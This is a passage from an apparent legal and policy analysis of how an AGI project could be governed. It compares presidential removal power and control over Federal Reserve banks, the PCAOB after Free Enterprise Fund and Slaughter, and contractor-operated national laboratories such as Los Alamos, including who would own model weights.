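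Ownership also gives a private body some protection that a public one lacks. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that he could not do this without authority from Congress. A nonprofit that owned an AGI project's weights could make the same argument if a president demanded them. Congress could still authorise a seizure, though it would have to pay compensation, and an existing statute might already give the president enough power.

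The nonprofit's ability to refuse orders therefore depends largely on whether it owns the computers and the weights it uses. If the state owns them, the nonprofit is only an operator, like the contractors that run the national laboratories, and its right to refuse an order depends on its contract. If the nonprofit owns them, it can refuse anyone who lacks legal authority to take them. But it can then refuse Congress's reasonable requests as well as the president's improper ones, and voters would have no way to replace directors who choose their own successors.

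## The Federal Reserve's regional banks: private ownership and public power

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has a Board of Governors in Washington, twelve regional Reserve Banks owned by commercial banks, and a committee of officials from both that sets interest rates. In *Trump v. Cook*, five justices confirmed that the Federal Reserve is an exception to the rule in *Slaughter*. The designers of an AGI project might hope that giving it private shareholders would qualify it for the same exception.

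### Inside a Reserve Bank

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York serves New York state, parts of New Jersey and Connecticut, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Every nationally chartered bank in the district and any state-chartered bank that joins the system must buy its stock. PolicyRisk's *Federal Reserve Banks* points out that these member banks cannot sell or pledge the stock, which makes it more of a legal obligation than an investment. Smaller banks receive a dividend of 6 per cent. Larger ones receive 6 per cent or the yield on ten-year government bonds, whichever is lower. The stock gives them no claim on the remaining profits, which go to the Treasury, and a larger holding brings no extra votes.

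Each Reserve Bank has nine directors in three classes.

| Directors | Who chooses them | Whom they represent | Do they choose the bank's president? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in Class A | Member banks | Member banks | No |
| Three in Class B | Member banks | The public | Yes |
| Three in Class C | Board of Governors | The public | Yes |

The Board of Governors also names one Class C director as chair and another as deputy chair each year, according to a notice quoted in Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Board Governors Name Chairs and Deputy Chairs*. The six directors in Classes B and C choose the bank's president for a five-year term, but the Board must approve their choice. *Insider Interest, Not Industry Influence* (Hayes 2019) describes how the New York bank replaced William Dudley, who announced his retirement in November 2017. The directors set up a search committee and invited comments. Less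 than six months later they chose John Williams, then president of the San Francisco bank.

A Reserve Bank's directors may dismiss its officers "at pleasure". The Board of Governors may suspend or remove any officer or director, and the statute requires only that it give the cause in writing. The member banks own all of the Reserve Bank's stock and elect six of its directors, but they have no part in choosing the Board that can remove those directors.

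### Five votes out of twelve

The Federal Open Market Committee sets a target for the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. It directs the New York bank to buy or sell government securities to move the rate towards the target. Under the U.S. Code section *Federal Open Market Committee*, the committee consists of the seven governors and five representatives of the Reserve Banks, who must be presidents or first vice presidents of those banks.

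New York always has one of the five seats. Cleveland and Chicago take turns in another, and the other nine banks share three seats in groups of three, so each of them votes one year in three. The boards of directors in each group elect the representative, and Class A directors do vote in these elections.

The bank presidents cannot outvote a united Board, but they can decide the result when the governors disagree. Five bank presidents and two governors can outvote the other five governors. Four governors who wanted to cut rates to help the U.S. president would need three bank presidents to join them.

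Choosing the committee's chair has not been enough to get President Trump the lower interest rates he had been demanding. His choice, Kevin Warsh, succeeded Jerome Powell in May 2026, but The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reported that the committee raised rates in September.

The Board alone, without the bank presidents, sets the interest rate that the Reserve Banks pay on commercial banks' reserves, which strongly influences market rates. It also authorises emergency lending. A bill that a House committee approved in 2018, but that Congress did not pass, would have given the rate-setting committee authority over both. It would also have given all twelve bank presidents a vote on that committee, so that they outnumbered the seven governors.

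### How long it takes to fill four seats

The president nominates the governors and the Senate confirms them. A governor's fourteen-year term is not renewable, but the chair and vice chairs hold those positions for renewable four-year terms (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The seven governors' terms are staggered so that one ends on 31 January of each even-numbered year. A president takes office in January of an odd-numbered year, so the first opening comes about a year later. The table shows the openings for a president who takes office in January 2029, assuming that no governor leaves early and the Senate confirms every nominee promptly.

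| Term ends | Time since the president took office | Seats the president has filled |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2030 | About 1 year | 1 |
| 31 January 2032 | About 3 years | 2 |
| 31 January 2034 | About 5 years | 3 |
| 31 January 2036 | About 7 years | 4 |

A president therefore fills two seats in four years and does not appoint a majority until about a year before the end of a second term. If the Senate refuses to confirm a successor, the sitting governor stays on.

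However, governors often leave before their terms end. Lisa Cook joined the Board in 2022 to complete the last two years of Janet Yellen's term, and then received a full term that runs until 2038. Two early departures would give a president four seats to fill in four years. A dismissal opens a seat just as a resignation does, so the number of seats a president can fill depends heavily on the rule for dismissing governors.

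### What four governors could do to the banks

A Board majority's strongest means of controlling the banks is its power over their officers. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Appointment and Removal of Federal Reserve Bank Members* (2019), a Justice Department opinion, concludes that the Board may dismiss a bank president at will, and that "cause" in this part of the statute means whatever reasons the Board has. After a dismissal, the Board could reject every successor until the directors proposed someone it liked, and it could also dismiss the directors. The first vice president might take over in the meantime, but the Board may dismiss that person too.

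Four governors might get the three extra votes they need on interest rates without dismissing any bank presidents, because the presidents would know that the governors could dismiss them. The Board can also suspend a Reserve Bank that breaks the Federal Reserve Act, take it over and, if necessary, liquidate it.

The presidents' five-year terms all end together, which gives the Board a chance to replace them without dismissing anyone. In December 2025 the Board unanimously reappointed eleven of the twelve for terms that began in March 2026. The twelfth, Raphael Bostic of Atlanta, had already decided to leave. The new terms end in 2031, so a Board majority that wanted to replace the presidents sooner would have to dismiss them or wait for them to resign.

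Also in December 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that anyone chosen to run a Reserve Bank must have lived in its district for at least three years. The rule would keep the banks closer to their regions, and it would probably have prevented Williams's move from the San Francisco bank to the New York one. Bessent cannot impose the rule, but four governors could in practice by refusing to approve anyone who did not meet it, and they could enforce it selectively.

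### Are bank presidents government officers?

Critics have long objected that Reserve Bank presidents help set national policy although neither the U.S. president nor the Senate chooses them. In the 1980s, John Melcher, a Democratic senator from Montana, sued over their votes. A district judge ruled against him in *Melcher v. Federal Open Market Committee* (1986), reasoning that the Reserve Banks are private corporations and their presidents private individuals, so the constitutional rules on appointing officers did not apply. The appeals court upheld the result in 1987, but on the ground that a senator with such a complaint should take it to Congress.

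In 2019 the Office of Legal Counsel also found the arrangement lawful, but it rejected the district judge's reasoning. It argued that a bank president on the committee must be an officer because the president helps to exercise a large and continuing federal power. The Office said this was true even though the presidents were in a minority, because every voting member shares in a committee's authority.

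Someone whom the Senate has not confirmed can only be an inferior officer, who must have a superior. The opinion identifies the Board of Governors as the bank presidents' superior because the Board can dismiss them at will. Although a bank's directors choose its president, the opinion treats the Board as making the appointment. It relies on *United States v. Hartwell* (1868), in which the Supreme Court treated a Treasury clerk as the secretary's appointee because the secretary had approved a subordinate's choice. The boards of directors, not the Board of Governors, also elect the bank presidents to the committee. The opinion concludes that the presidents need no second appointment for this role because setting interest rates is closely related to the job they already have.

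The argument is ingenious, but it makes the bank presidents easier to dismiss. The private nondelegation doctrine would threaten their votes if they were private individuals, so the argument treats them as inferior officers, whose position depends on the Board. The *Melcher* judge had suggested that the Board needed cause to dismiss them. The Office of Legal Counsel replied that, because the governors are also protected from removal without cause, this would create the kind of two-layer protection that the Supreme Court struck down in 2010.

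Courts have treated the Reserve Banks as arms of the federal government for some purposes but not for others. In a 1974 dispute over state tax, the federal appeals court in Boston called them "plainly and predominantly fiscal arms of the federal government". In *Lewis v. United States* (1982), another appeals court held that a man injured by a Reserve Bank's vehicle could not sue the United States, because the bank was not a federal agency under the tort statute. The U.S. Attorney General's *Applicability of the Service Contract Act of 1965 to Federal Reserve Banks* (1978) concludes that the banks must follow a labour law for government contracts. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, suggests that Congress could also require them to comply with the Freedom of Information Act.

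A Reserve Bank looks private under the test in *Lebron*, because the government appoints only three of its nine directors. Justice Kennedy's approach in the second Amtrak case would encourage a court to consider the Board's supervision and its power to dismiss all nine, which make the Bank look much more governmental. The Office of Legal Counsel noted both cases and left the question open.

### Trump v. Cook

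On 20 August 2025 Bill Pulte, who heads the Federal Housing Finance Agency, accused Cook of mortgage fraud. In 2021, before she joined the Board, she had taken out mortgages on homes in Michigan and Georgia two weeks apart, and Pulte alleged that she had described each home as her principal residence. Within 30 minutes Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" Five days later he sent her a dismissal letter. No president had ever tried to fire a governor. Cook denied wrongdoing and sued, and a district judge ordered the Board to let her keep working.

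In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court left that order in place by five votes to four. Under the Federal Reserve Act, a governor serves for fourteen years unless "sooner removed for cause by the President", and the Act does not mention a hearing. Chief Justice Roberts held that Cook was entitled to one anyway, because the Court had said in 1901 that an officer with a fixed term must have notice and a hearing before dismissal, and Congress wrote the Act twelve years later against that background. The president must explain the evidence, give the governor a way to answer it, perhaps only in writing, and set a deadline for the answer. A post demanding Cook's resignation did not meet these requirements, though the president need not hold anything like a trial.

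Roberts rejected both sides' definitions of "cause" without deciding whether the alleged fraud would justify dismissal. The government argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough, and that no court could review the president's judgment. Cook argued that only ineligibility or failings in office qualified as cause. Roberts set a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Courts must ask whether the reason shows real unfitness or is an excuse to install someone more congenial.

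The government had expressly declined to challenge the constitutionality of the governors' protection from removal. Justice Clarence Thomas challenged it in his dissent, and Roberts replied with the history of the early national banks. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791, let the charter lapse in 1811 and chartered the Second Bank in 1816. Private stockholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and the president appointed and could remove the other five. Roberts argued that both banks show the founders wanted to keep monetary policy free of political interference, and that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition.

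Thomas answered that the early banks had no power to govern anyone. The Federal Reserve Board, by contrast, can fine a bank $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules, regulate debit card fees and ban individuals from working in banking. Thomas also doubted that the founders of the Federal Reserve saw themselves as continuing an American tradition. Paul Warburg, who helped design it, admired Germany's central bank and compared the American system to Europe's in the time of the Medicis.

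Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought the Court should have issued a brief order in the autumn of 2025 instead of deciding so many difficult questions early in a lawsuit. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed and particularly objected to settling a constitutional question that the parties had not argued. She found the ruling in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. The Board plainly exercises executive power under that decision's test when it fines a bank. Barrett asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception to it.

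Roberts replied that the tradition can change as the economy does. That explains why a modern central bank may have more power over monetary policy than the Second Bank did, but it does little to explain the fines and bans. Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave a more practical reason in his concurrence, writing that leaving the Federal Reserve's status open could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. Barrett has the stronger legal argument, but a later Court would have to consider the same economic risk before acting on it.

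### The second attempt to dismiss Cook

Roberts said the president could try again if he followed the proper procedure, and Trump tried again within weeks. The White House wrote to Cook in August 2026 that he was considering dismissing her. On 7 October he created a "committee of inquiry" to investigate her, using President Taft's name for an inquiry that Roberts mentions in his opinion. Its members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and Keith Sonderling, who runs the Office of Government Ethics. They will advise on whether there is cause to remove her.

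The committee first planned a closed hearing for early November and then moved it to 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). The law firm also reports that Cook's lawyers responded to the allegations by saying she correctly declared the Michigan house as her main home and described the Georgia property as a vacation home in her mortgage application.

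On 17 November Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, told the White House that she would not take part in its hearing unless it changed the process. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* reported that he objected to Hassett, who he said had prejudged the matter in public comments. He also complained that Cook would have to hand over documents immediately, while the White House could keep its own until seven days before the hearing. The committee had not told him what standard it would use for "cause". The administration has threatened to proceed without her and to draw adverse inferences from her absence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

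Refusing is risky for Cook, because the Supreme Court promised her only a modest opportunity to respond, and a judge may think she had one. But a hearing does not settle whether Trump has sufficient cause to dismiss her. If he dismisses her again, a court can consider whether he wanted an honest regulator or a more compliant one, and his long campaign for lower interest rates will be part of the evidence. Meanwhile, her lawsuit continues before the district judge.

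### Private ownership or monetary history?

When Roberts discusses "cause" in his opinion, he notes that the Federal Reserve consists largely of privately owned banks whose representatives help set its policies, and he treats this as a reason to make dismissal difficult. He also quotes Alexander Hamilton's argument that people would trust the First Bank only if it was "under a private not a public Direction". Government lawyers had themselves accepted the Court's earlier description of the Federal Reserve as "quasi-private".

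But when Roberts explains why the protection is constitutional, he relies on monetary policy. He emphasizes that the Federal Reserve remains consistent with the principle behind the early banks, that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy. Cook's position also suggests that the protection does not depend on private ownership, since she sits on the Board, a federal agency with no shareholders, and the member banks neither chose her nor can dismiss her. Roberts adds in a footnote that the Court is not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers only weakly connected to monetary policy. He thus limits the exception according to the institution's work, and private stock would not extend it to other work.

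This makes the exception very hard to copy. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes it as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*, and predicts that the Court will look for founding-era precedents in future cases. An AGI project has no such precedents. Congress could attach the project to the Federal Reserve, but the footnote suggests that the exception would not cover any new regulatory powers.

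If Congress copied the structure of the regional Reserve Banks for AI, it could require large technology companies to buy stock in several regional AI laboratories and let them elect most of the directors. The laboratories would need public supervision if they regulated anyone, and Congress might create a central board with power to approve and dismiss their heads. The president would appoint the board's members and, without an exception like the one for monetary policy, could dismiss them at will. He could then get the head of any laboratory dismissed by replacing the board's members.

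The early banks are also a warning about relying on shareholders to protect a bank from the president. Andrew Jackson could not dismiss most of the Second Bank's directors, because stockholders elected them, but in 1832 he vetoed the renewal of its charter. In 1833, three years before the old charter expired, he decided to stop depositing the government's money there. When his Treasury secretary, William Duane, refused to give the order, Jackson dismissed him and appointed Roger Taney, who gave it, and the bank lost its largest customer.

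## The PCAOB: a nonprofit regulator and the 2010 Supreme Court ruling

Congress tried another private form in 2002, when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate the firms that audit companies' accounts. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation without shareholders, and Congress declared in the statute that it is not a government agency. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down its members' protection from dismissal and left everything else in place. Since then the SEC, the federal securities regulator that appoints the five members, has replaced most of the board three times.

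### Why Congress chose a nonprofit

Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Until then, the accounting profession had largely supervised itself. After the scandal, almost everyone in Congress believed that self-regulation had failed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, passed the House by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0, and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July 2002.

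Congress modeled the PCAOB on the private bodies that already disciplined stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision, but tried to keep auditors from controlling it. Its five members work full time, and exactly two must be current or former certified public accountants. Members may not take money from an accounting firm, apart from a fixed pension. They serve staggered five-year terms, with a limit of two, and remain in office until the SEC appoints a successor.

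The nonprofit form let the board hire people whom the civil service could not afford. Under the U.S. Code, the PCAOB may pay its staff at levels comparable to the private sector, and nobody who works there counts as a federal employee. In 2010 its chair earned $673,000 a year and the other members $547,000.

### What the board does and who pays for it

No firm may audit a public company, broker or dealer in the United States without registering with the PCAOB. The board writes auditing and ethics standards, inspects firms, and can demand documents and testimony. It can regulate how firms hire, promote and supervise their auditors, and which clients they accept. In 2010 it could fine a firm up to $15 million and an individual up to $750,000, cancel a firm's registration, or ban someone from registered firms for life. Wilfully breaking one of the board's rules is a federal crime punishable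 by up to 20 years in prison.

Auditors pay the PCAOB registration and annual fees, but most of its money comes from an "accounting support fee" charged to the companies they audit. For 2026 the SEC approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million and a support fee of $306.0 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). Public companies owe $280.3 million of the fee, and brokers and dealers owe $25.7 million. Congress does not vote on this money each year, so an appropriations committee cannot cut it and a government shutdown does not interrupt it.

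The SEC has most of the control that Congress gave up. It approves the PCAOB's budget and fee every year. No PCAOB rule takes effect until the SEC approves it, and the SEC can add to a rule or delete parts of it. The SEC can also reduce or cancel the board's penalties and relieve the board of responsibility for enforcing any part of the law. The board needs the SEC's approval to go to court.

### Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB

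The PCAOB inspected Beckstead and Watts, a Nevada accounting firm, criticised its auditing and opened a formal investigation. In 2006 the firm and the Free Enterprise Fund, a nonprofit to which it belonged, sued the board, arguing that it exercised executive power without answering to the president. The investigation had not led to any penalty, and government lawyers said the firm should break a rule, be punished and then appeal against the punishment. The Supreme Court said that plaintiffs do not normally have to "bet the farm" to test a law. A company that objected to the structure of an AI regulator could therefore probably sue as soon as the regulator began investigating it.

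In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), both sides agreed that the PCAOB was part of the government for constitutional purposes and that its members were officers of the United States. Arguing otherwise would have been hard under the test in the Amtrak billboard case, because Congress created the board and a federal agency appoints all its members. The clause under which the board is not an agency kept its staff off the government pay scale but played no part in the constitutional argument.

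The case was about two layers of protection from removal. The first covered board members. The SEC could dismiss a member only after a formal hearing and a finding that she had wilfully broken the law or the board's rules, wilfully abused her authority, or failed without good reason to enforce the rules. She could then ask a court to review the finding. Chief Justice Roberts noted that cheating on her taxes would not have been grounds for dismissal. The second layer covered the SEC's own commissioners. The statute creating the SEC does not mention their removal, but both sides assumed that they had the same protection as FTC commissioners, and the Court decided the case on that assumption.

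Roberts, writing for five justices, held that Congress could not combine the two layers of protection. If the SEC could dismiss a board member at will, it would be responsible for everything she did, and the president could hold it accountable for her work as well as its own. Because it needed a serious reason, it was responsible only for deciding whether one existed. The president could not overrule that decision unless it was so unreasonable that it amounted to misconduct by the commissioners. As a result, nobody whom voters could hold accountable had full control of the board. Roberts also worried that Congress could keep adding layers, because the government's lawyer had declined to concede that even five would be too many.

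Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with three colleagues, replied that striking out the inner layer would not help the president. If the president wanted to remove a board member and the SEC wanted to keep her, the commissioners' own protection would still defeat him. The inner layer could also help the president when the SEC wanted to dismiss a member he wanted to keep, and the Court was removing it. Roberts answered that the inner layer gave the commissioners an excuse, since they could tell the president that they lacked good cause to dismiss somebody, but Breyer pointed out that commissioners with secure jobs did not need one.

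They also disagreed about how much the SEC controlled the board by other means. Breyer listed the SEC's powers over the board's rules, penalties and budget, and called its control "virtually absolute." Roberts thought that cutting a whole organisation's budget was a poor way to correct one of its members, and that the Act gave the SEC no effective power to start or stop a particular investigation. Breyer also thought the members should be protected from losing their jobs over unpopular decisions, because they judge disciplinary cases and need technical expertise.

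Breyer was right that the 2010 ruling gave the president almost no new power at first. It greatly increased the SEC's power over the board, because the SEC could now dismiss a member for any reason.

### The board survives without its protection

The accounting firm, Beckstead and Watts, had asked the Court to invalidate everything the board did. Roberts struck down only the limits on dismissing board members, because the rest of the Act could work without them and he saw no sign that Congress would have preferred no board at all. The firm won a declaration that it was entitled to be regulated by a body accountable to the executive, and the PCAOB continued to inspect auditors. Roberts mentioned other changes Congress could make, such as turning the board into an advisory panel, but Congress has not adopted any of them.

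The ruling also settled who may appoint such a board. The challengers argued that the members were principal officers, so the president had to appoint them. Roberts held that they were inferior officers, partly because the ruling had removed their protection and the SEC could now dismiss them at will. He also held that the SEC is a department and that its commissioners are jointly its head, so they could appoint the board. Congress can therefore let a commission choose the board of another public body by majority vote, with no role for the president or the Senate, if its members are inferior officers.

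### Three new boards in nine years

The SEC did not use its new freedom at once. James Doty, who became the board's chair in 2011, stayed for about two years after his term expired in 2015. In December 2017, the SEC, under a chair appointed by President Trump, named five new board members, who took office over the following months. The board's new chair, William Duhnke, had been a senior Republican aide in the Senate. Expired terms made this change easier, and the SEC did not have to publicly dismiss a chair.

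On 4 June 2021, less than two months after Gary Gensler became SEC chair under President Biden, the SEC dismissed PCAOB chair William Duhnke and announced that it would seek candidates for all five board seats. The SEC's two Republican commissioners, Hester Peirce and Elad Roisman, objected that their colleagues had acted hastily and set a troubling precedent. When Erica Williams took over as PCAOB chair in January 2022, only one of the previous members remained.

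In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to abolish the board. On 22 May the House passed a large tax and spending bill with a provision that would have moved the PCAOB's work into the SEC within a year. In June the Senate parliamentarian advised that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. Supporters would have needed sixty votes to keep it, so they dropped it. Williams announced her resignation the next month and left on 22 July. Ho (2026), in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*, reports that the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, had pushed her out. George Botic, a board member, became acting chair.

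The SEC named most of a new board on 30 January 2026 and kept Botic as a member. Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner at the accounting firm Ernst & Young, became chair on 10 February. The PCAOB's (2026) announcement of the ceremony, held at the SEC, quotes him thanking Atkins, Peirce and a third commissioner, Mark Uyeda, for their faith in him. Peirce had objected to the 2021 dismissal, but by 2026 both parties treated the board as something a new SEC majority could replace. *SEC Appoints New PCAOB Board Members* (2026) reports that another member, Mark Calabria, came from the White House budget office and had been advising the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Kyle Hauptman, who had chaired the credit union regulator, did not take his seat until 10 August (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman*).

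*PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* (Ho, 2026) reports that the new chair earns about $323,000, 52 per cent less than the previous chair, and the other new members earn about $317,000, 42 per cent less than their predecessors. Daniel Goelzer, a founding member of the board, told Ho that the 2010 ruling helped make the cuts possible. The original salaries matched those at the private body that sets accounting standards, because Congress expected the PCAOB's members to be technical experts. After the ruling, it became customary to replace members when control of the SEC changed parties, which made it easier to pay them like other political appointees. Goelzer thought lower pay might discourage people who mainly wanted the salary, but would also make it hard for some well-qualified people to accept a seat.

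The board itself has shrunk more slowly. Its 2026 budget was 9.4 per cent below the previous year's. In November 2026 it approved a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), which would bring the two-year fall to about 12 per cent. It has also reorganised several offices and in August was planning to close the one that represented investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

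The SEC may also be taking over some of the board's work without waiting for Congress. In March 2026 it advertised for lawyers to run a new group on auditing violations. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggested that the SEC might be replacing the PCAOB as the main enforcer against auditors. The SEC's chief accountant had complained that firms drag out the PCAOB's cases, which the law keeps confidential until they end. On 5 August the SEC formally announced the group, which its enforcement director said was meant to "crack down on bad actors" in the profession, according to Bracewell's *The SEC’s Mixed Message* (2026).

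This does not prove that the SEC intends to take enforcement work away from the PCAOB, since both bodies have always been able to bring cases against auditors. Only Congress can dissolve the corporation, by passing an Act, but the SEC can withdraw the PCAOB's enforcement responsibilities if it finds that doing so serves the public interest. An executive that controlled the SEC could therefore leave the board in existence with little to do.

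### The chain of command after Slaughter

Until June 2026, a president who wanted to change the PCAOB usually had to wait until his appointees controlled the SEC. *Slaughter* concerned only the FTC, but the SEC regulates companies in much the same ways, and its statute, unlike the FTC's, has no clause limiting the removal of commissioners. The president can therefore very probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will, and they can do the same to the PCAOB's members.

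The table applies Breyer's argument to a board member who has done nothing that would have counted as cause under the 2002 Act.

| Who wants her out | 2002 to 2010 | 2010 to *Slaughter* | Since *Slaughter* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president and the SEC | She stays | She goes | She goes |
| The president, against the SEC's wishes | She stays | She stays | She goes if he is willing to dismiss commissioners |
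| The SEC, against the president's wishes | She stays | She goes | She probably stays if he threatens the commissioners in time |

A president could dismiss the commissioners who refused and leave the decision to the others. He would not have to wait for the Senate to confirm replacements, because the SEC's rules let the remaining members act when fewer than three are in office. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* left open whether a president can directly remove an inferior officer whom someone else appointed. This hardly matters for the PCAOB, because he can get the same result through the SEC.

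A dismissed board member might argue that her protection from removal applies again. The Court struck it down in 2010 because the SEC commissioners, who could remove her, were protected too, and their protection has now gone. The U.S. Code still prints the clause, and the old cases on inferior officers allow one layer of protection. Congress could also pass the clause again and defend it on the same grounds. Either argument would be difficult to win, because the recent cases allow protection only for inferior officers with limited duties, and the PCAOB makes policy for a whole industry. Restoring the protection would also weaken the 2010 finding that the members are inferior officers.

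### What the nonprofit form still provides

The PCAOB can still hire outside the civil service, pay its staff more than most agencies can and fund itself through fees. These advantages would matter to an AGI project, which would compete for researchers with companies that pay far more than any government department. As a corporation, the PCAOB can also own property, so a project with the same legal form could own its computers and model weights. But whoever supervised the project could replace its directors and have their successors hand over the weights.

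The value of the other advantages also depends on the supervising agency. In 2026 the SEC pressed the board to halve its chair's pay, although the statute still allowed the board to pay market salaries. Congress could protect a similar body better by writing the fee and a minimum salary into law, instead of letting an agency approve them every year. That would suit an inspectorate about the size of the PCAOB, which AI companies could fund without much difficulty. It would be much harder to fund a project that needed billions of dollars for computing, because the companies would have a strong reason to ask Congress to repeal such a large levy.

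## Contractor-operated national laboratories

An AGI project would need scientists whom the civil service could not afford and billions of dollars of equipment. The US Army had a similar problem in 1943, when it built a secret laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to design an atomic bomb, and it hired the University of California to run it. The Department of Energy, which later inherited Los Alamos, uses the same arrangement at nearly all its national laboratories. Under this arrangement, called government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO), the state owns the site and equipment, while a university or company employs the staff. A president who wants something from such a laboratory has to deal with an institution he does not run, but the department's contracts make it hard for that institution to refuse.

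### The 1943 contract

Early in the Second World War, President Roosevelt asked the country's leading universities to help develop new weapons. Ernest Lawrence, who directed Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, urged the University of California to respond, and in 1943 it lent its scientific leadership to Los Alamos (Pelfrey 2018, *History's Coils*). The university employed the civilian scientists and handled pay and purchasing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb programme for the Army, controlled the site, its security and its purpose. Robert Underhill, who signed for the university, did not at first know what the laboratory was meant to build.

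Groves planned to make the scientists Army officers. Several objected, and the physicist Robert Bacher joined only on condition that his letter of acceptance would become his resignation the day the laboratory became military. The Army dropped the plan. This is good early evidence for the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) form, since people employed by a university could refuse to wear a uniform. But Groves also gave way because he could not build a bomb without them, and employees who were easier to replace might have had less success.

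After the war, Robert Sproul, president of the University of California, told the regents he wanted to "get rid of bomb-making, plutonium and New Mexico", according to Fox News' *U. of California Re-Awarded Los Alamos Labs Contract*. The historian Gregg Herken told Fox News that the Army pressed the university to continue. It did, and ran Los Alamos alone until 2006.

### Sixteen laboratories out of seventeen

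Contractors operate 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Federal managers run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, with a staff of mostly federal employees and support contractors. The 16 contractor-operated laboratories are federally funded research and development centers. Under federal procurement rules, such a center meets a long-term research need that the government cannot meet as well with its own staff or an ordinary contract. It gets unusual access to government plans and other companies' data. In return it must act in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and generally not compete with private firms.

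Triad National Security has operated Los Alamos since 2018 under a management and operating (M&O) contract with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation, formed Triad, whose only business is running the laboratory. Triad looks private under the tests the courts use for such bodies, and it needs no government power over outsiders to do research.

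### Term, money and the yearly score

NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, which contains the contract as amended to January 2026, sets a first term of five years and five further option years, which NNSA alone decides whether to use. GovCon Wire's *NNSA Extends Triad National Security's Los Alamos Lab O&M Contract Period* (2022) reported that NNSA had used all five, extending the contract to October 2028, and put the contract's potential value at $25 billion over ten years. By 29 January 2026 the government had committed $32.1 billion, about $5 billion of it in the previous twelve months.

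Nearly all of this pays the laboratory's costs. For the year from November 2023, Triad had a fixed fee of $21.8 million for ordinary operations, about 1 per cent of the contract's cost estimate, and could earn up to $27.8 million more for performance. In total, it received $47.2 million of the possible $49.7 million.

NNSA scores Triad's performance. It tries to agree on the criteria with Triad each year, but it can impose them and can revise them until 60 days before the year ends. One NNSA official decides the award. In 2020 Los Alamos missed its target for trial plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, because equipment failed and some processes went wrong, according to NNSA's *LANL 2020 Performance Evaluation Report* (2020). Triad still earned $42.5 million of a possible $45.5 million for the contract's second year.

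The contracting officer, the NNSA official who can sign and change the contract, can take between 26 and 100 per cent of the year's fee for the worst breaches of safety or secrecy. Even the full fee is small beside a $5 billion budget, but it is most of what Triad's owners can gain from the contract. An administration could use the yearly criteria to reward a laboratory for quickly adopting the administration's preferred AI policy, without telling any scientist what to conclude.

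### The director and senior staff

Triad employs the director, but the person in charge of the site must be acceptable to the contracting officer. NNSA also lists the director and other key people in the contract, and a modification revised that list (NNSA, 2025). If Triad replaces one of them without approval during their first three years in the post, it must normally forfeit three years of reimbursed pay for that position. This discourages Triad from removing a director whom NNSA wants to keep.

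NNSA can also ask Triad to take an employee off the work if it considers the person incompetent, careless or insubordinate, or thinks that keeping them would harm the department's mission. If Triad does not, the contracting officer can require it with the approval of either the NNSA administrator or the energy secretary. The same power extends to the laboratory director for "serious contract performance deficiencies". The president appoints the administrator and the secretary and can dismiss both, so he can get a director removed through either of them. He would have to claim that the laboratory had performed badly, which officials who work for him would judge.

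As an exception, NNSA states that the removal clause does not affect the scientific integrity of people who must give the president or Congress independent technical judgments about the nuclear stockpile.

### Data, software and model weights

Los Alamos belongs to the United States, and NNSA's *FY 2023 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* describes it as in the Department of Energy's custody. At some other laboratories, the federal government leases the land. The Department of Energy's contract for Berkeley, *Contract No. DE-AC02-05CH11231*, covers "Government-owned or leased land, buildings, utilities, equipment", and the University of California owns the land under much of the site. A landlord can make demands when a lease ends but does not own the laboratory's computers.

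At Los Alamos the government also owns all technical data and software that Triad first produces under the contract. Model weights are recorded technical information, so weights that Triad trained there would almost certainly belong to the government. The contracting officer could demand a copy at any time, though Triad could keep using the data for its own purposes, subject to secrecy and patent rules.

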